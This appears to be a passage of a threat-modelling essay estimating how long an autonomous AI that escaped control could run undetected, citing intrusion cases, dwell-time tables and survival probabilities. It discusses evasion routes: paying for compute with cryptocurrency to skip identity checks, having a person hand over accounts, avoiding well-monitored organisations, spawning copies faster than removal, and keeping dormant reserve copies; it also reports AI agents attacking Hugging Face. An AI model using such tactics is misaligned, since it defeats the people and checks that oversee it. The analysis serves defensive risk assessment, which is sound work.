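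Other people could still notice it. A payment might fail, somebody might complain about spam, or the police might trace a fraud back to the server. If the AI had paid with a stolen card, the cardholder might see the charge on the next monthly statement. But if it paid with its own money and harmed nobody, none of these people would have a reason to look. It could then stay until the money ran out, and statistics on human intruders wouldn't help us estimate how long that would take.

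Identity checks are the main obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current models cannot reliably pass cloud providers' checks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, reports the same weakness. A failed check might stop an AI on its first day, or at least make someone suspicious.

These checks protect only the providers that carry them out, though. Qu and colleagues point to a growing number of services that sell computing power or model access for cryptocurrency, which an AI can hold without proving who it is. A person could also pass the check and hand over the account. Closing that account would then stop the AI, however much money it had left.

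### Would an AI be more patient, or easier to catch?

An AI has no obvious need to send a ransom note, so it might go undetected for about as long as intruders engaged in espionage, whose median stay is months instead of days. But it still needs money, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may discover that illegal work pays better than legal work. Victims of fraud and extortion complain, which could expose the AI sooner.

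An AI might also be more patient than human intruders, since it needs no salary and doesn't get bored. It could wait for months if its computing costs were low enough. But it would have to avoid mistakes during that time, and because agents build on their own earlier output, a small error can spread through everything that follows. For example, an AI working alone might lose track of which account it used last week, keep logging in from the wrong one and set off an alarm, whereas a human spy could ask a colleague. Such mistakes should become less common as agents become more reliable over long tasks.

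Copies of the same AI might expose one another by behaving alike. *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, reports that its engineers found a mining campaign in November 2025 because similar techniques had appeared in several customers' accounts. The miners were also greedy, running their software within ten minutes of getting in and setting up groups of servers that could each grow to 999 machines.

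Copies of an AI might vary more than copies of a mining program. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the models used different methods to transfer files and set up each new machine. The model file itself would probably stay the same, but finding it on a machine would be strong evidence of an intrusion only if the model were unreleased, because thousands of people may legitimately have a copy of a freely available one.

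Finally, defenders also have AI. AWS credits its discovery of the miners partly to a system that uses AI to connect weak signals from different sources, and a similar system eventually alerted Hugging Face to the July attack. If such tools spread, future dwell times will be shorter than past ones suggest. However, AWS sells its system and doesn't say how many days the miners had been active when it found them. An AI could also avoid organisations with good monitoring if it could tell which ones they were.

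### Noticing, recognising and removing it

Somebody could notice a small AI without realising what it was. An administrator who found an unfamiliar program using a GPU would probably suspect a coin miner and delete it. That would end the dwell time on that machine, but nobody would know that an autonomous AI existed, and its other copies could keep running. An AI could therefore go unrecognised for much longer than any one copy went unnoticed. OpenAI had a similar problem even with its own agents. An internal team saw the agents' message board 55 days before the company connected them with the attack on Hugging Face.

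Intruders can remain in a network even after they are noticed. In the federal mining case, officials noticed the intruders in April, but CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) dates the agency's response from mid-June to mid-July. The response therefore began at least six weeks after the intruders were noticed.

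An AI with many copies might never be completely removed. Qu and colleagues describe a race in which the AI persists if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. The ShadowRay group similarly replaced its online accounts faster than they could be removed for good. GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the group's account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November the group had a new one on GitHub. After a second removal on 17 November, the group returned in less than a day.

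*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a "shadow population" of agents that keep running after their original operator believes it has switched them off. They might run on the servers of many companies in several countries, so that no single organisation could shut them all down.

A very small AI is less likely to be discovered but much easier to remove. If only one copy exists, deleting it eliminates the AI, even if the person who deletes it mistakes it for a coin miner. Extra copies make the AI harder to eliminate, but each one gives someone another chance to notice it. Keeping a few inactive copies in reserve, as the BRICKSTORM group did with its backdoors, would be a compromise. Inactive copies need disk space but no GPU.

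### Conditional ranges

How long the AI lasts before somebody notices it depends mostly on how it gets its computing power and money.

| If the AI | Reference class | Time until somebody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Extorts money or destroys data | Ransomware | Days |
| Takes computing power from a monitored network | The federal mining case | 1 to 3 months |
| Works under a false identity | North Korean IT workers | About 4 months |
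| Keeps a small program on unmonitored devices and runs its model elsewhere | BRICKSTORM intrusions | About a year for the small program |
| Rents servers and pays for them | None | Anything from a failed identity check on the first day to as long as the money lasts |

The one-to-three-month range comes from a single case and is the weakest in the table. All the ranges come only from detected intrusions, so they may be too short for the best-hidden systems.

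The constant-rate model used for human intrusions gives a rough idea of the chance that an AI would last a whole year. With the 122-day median for espionage and IT workers, the chance is

2^(−365/122) = 13 percent.

With the 393-day mean for BRICKSTORM, it is

e^(−365/393) = 40 percent.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume that an AI would be exactly as hard to notice as the human intruders in each group, which nobody has tested. The 40 percent also covers only the small program on the unmonitored device. The model would run on another machine, where somebody else might notice it, so the whole system would be less likely to stay hidden for a year.
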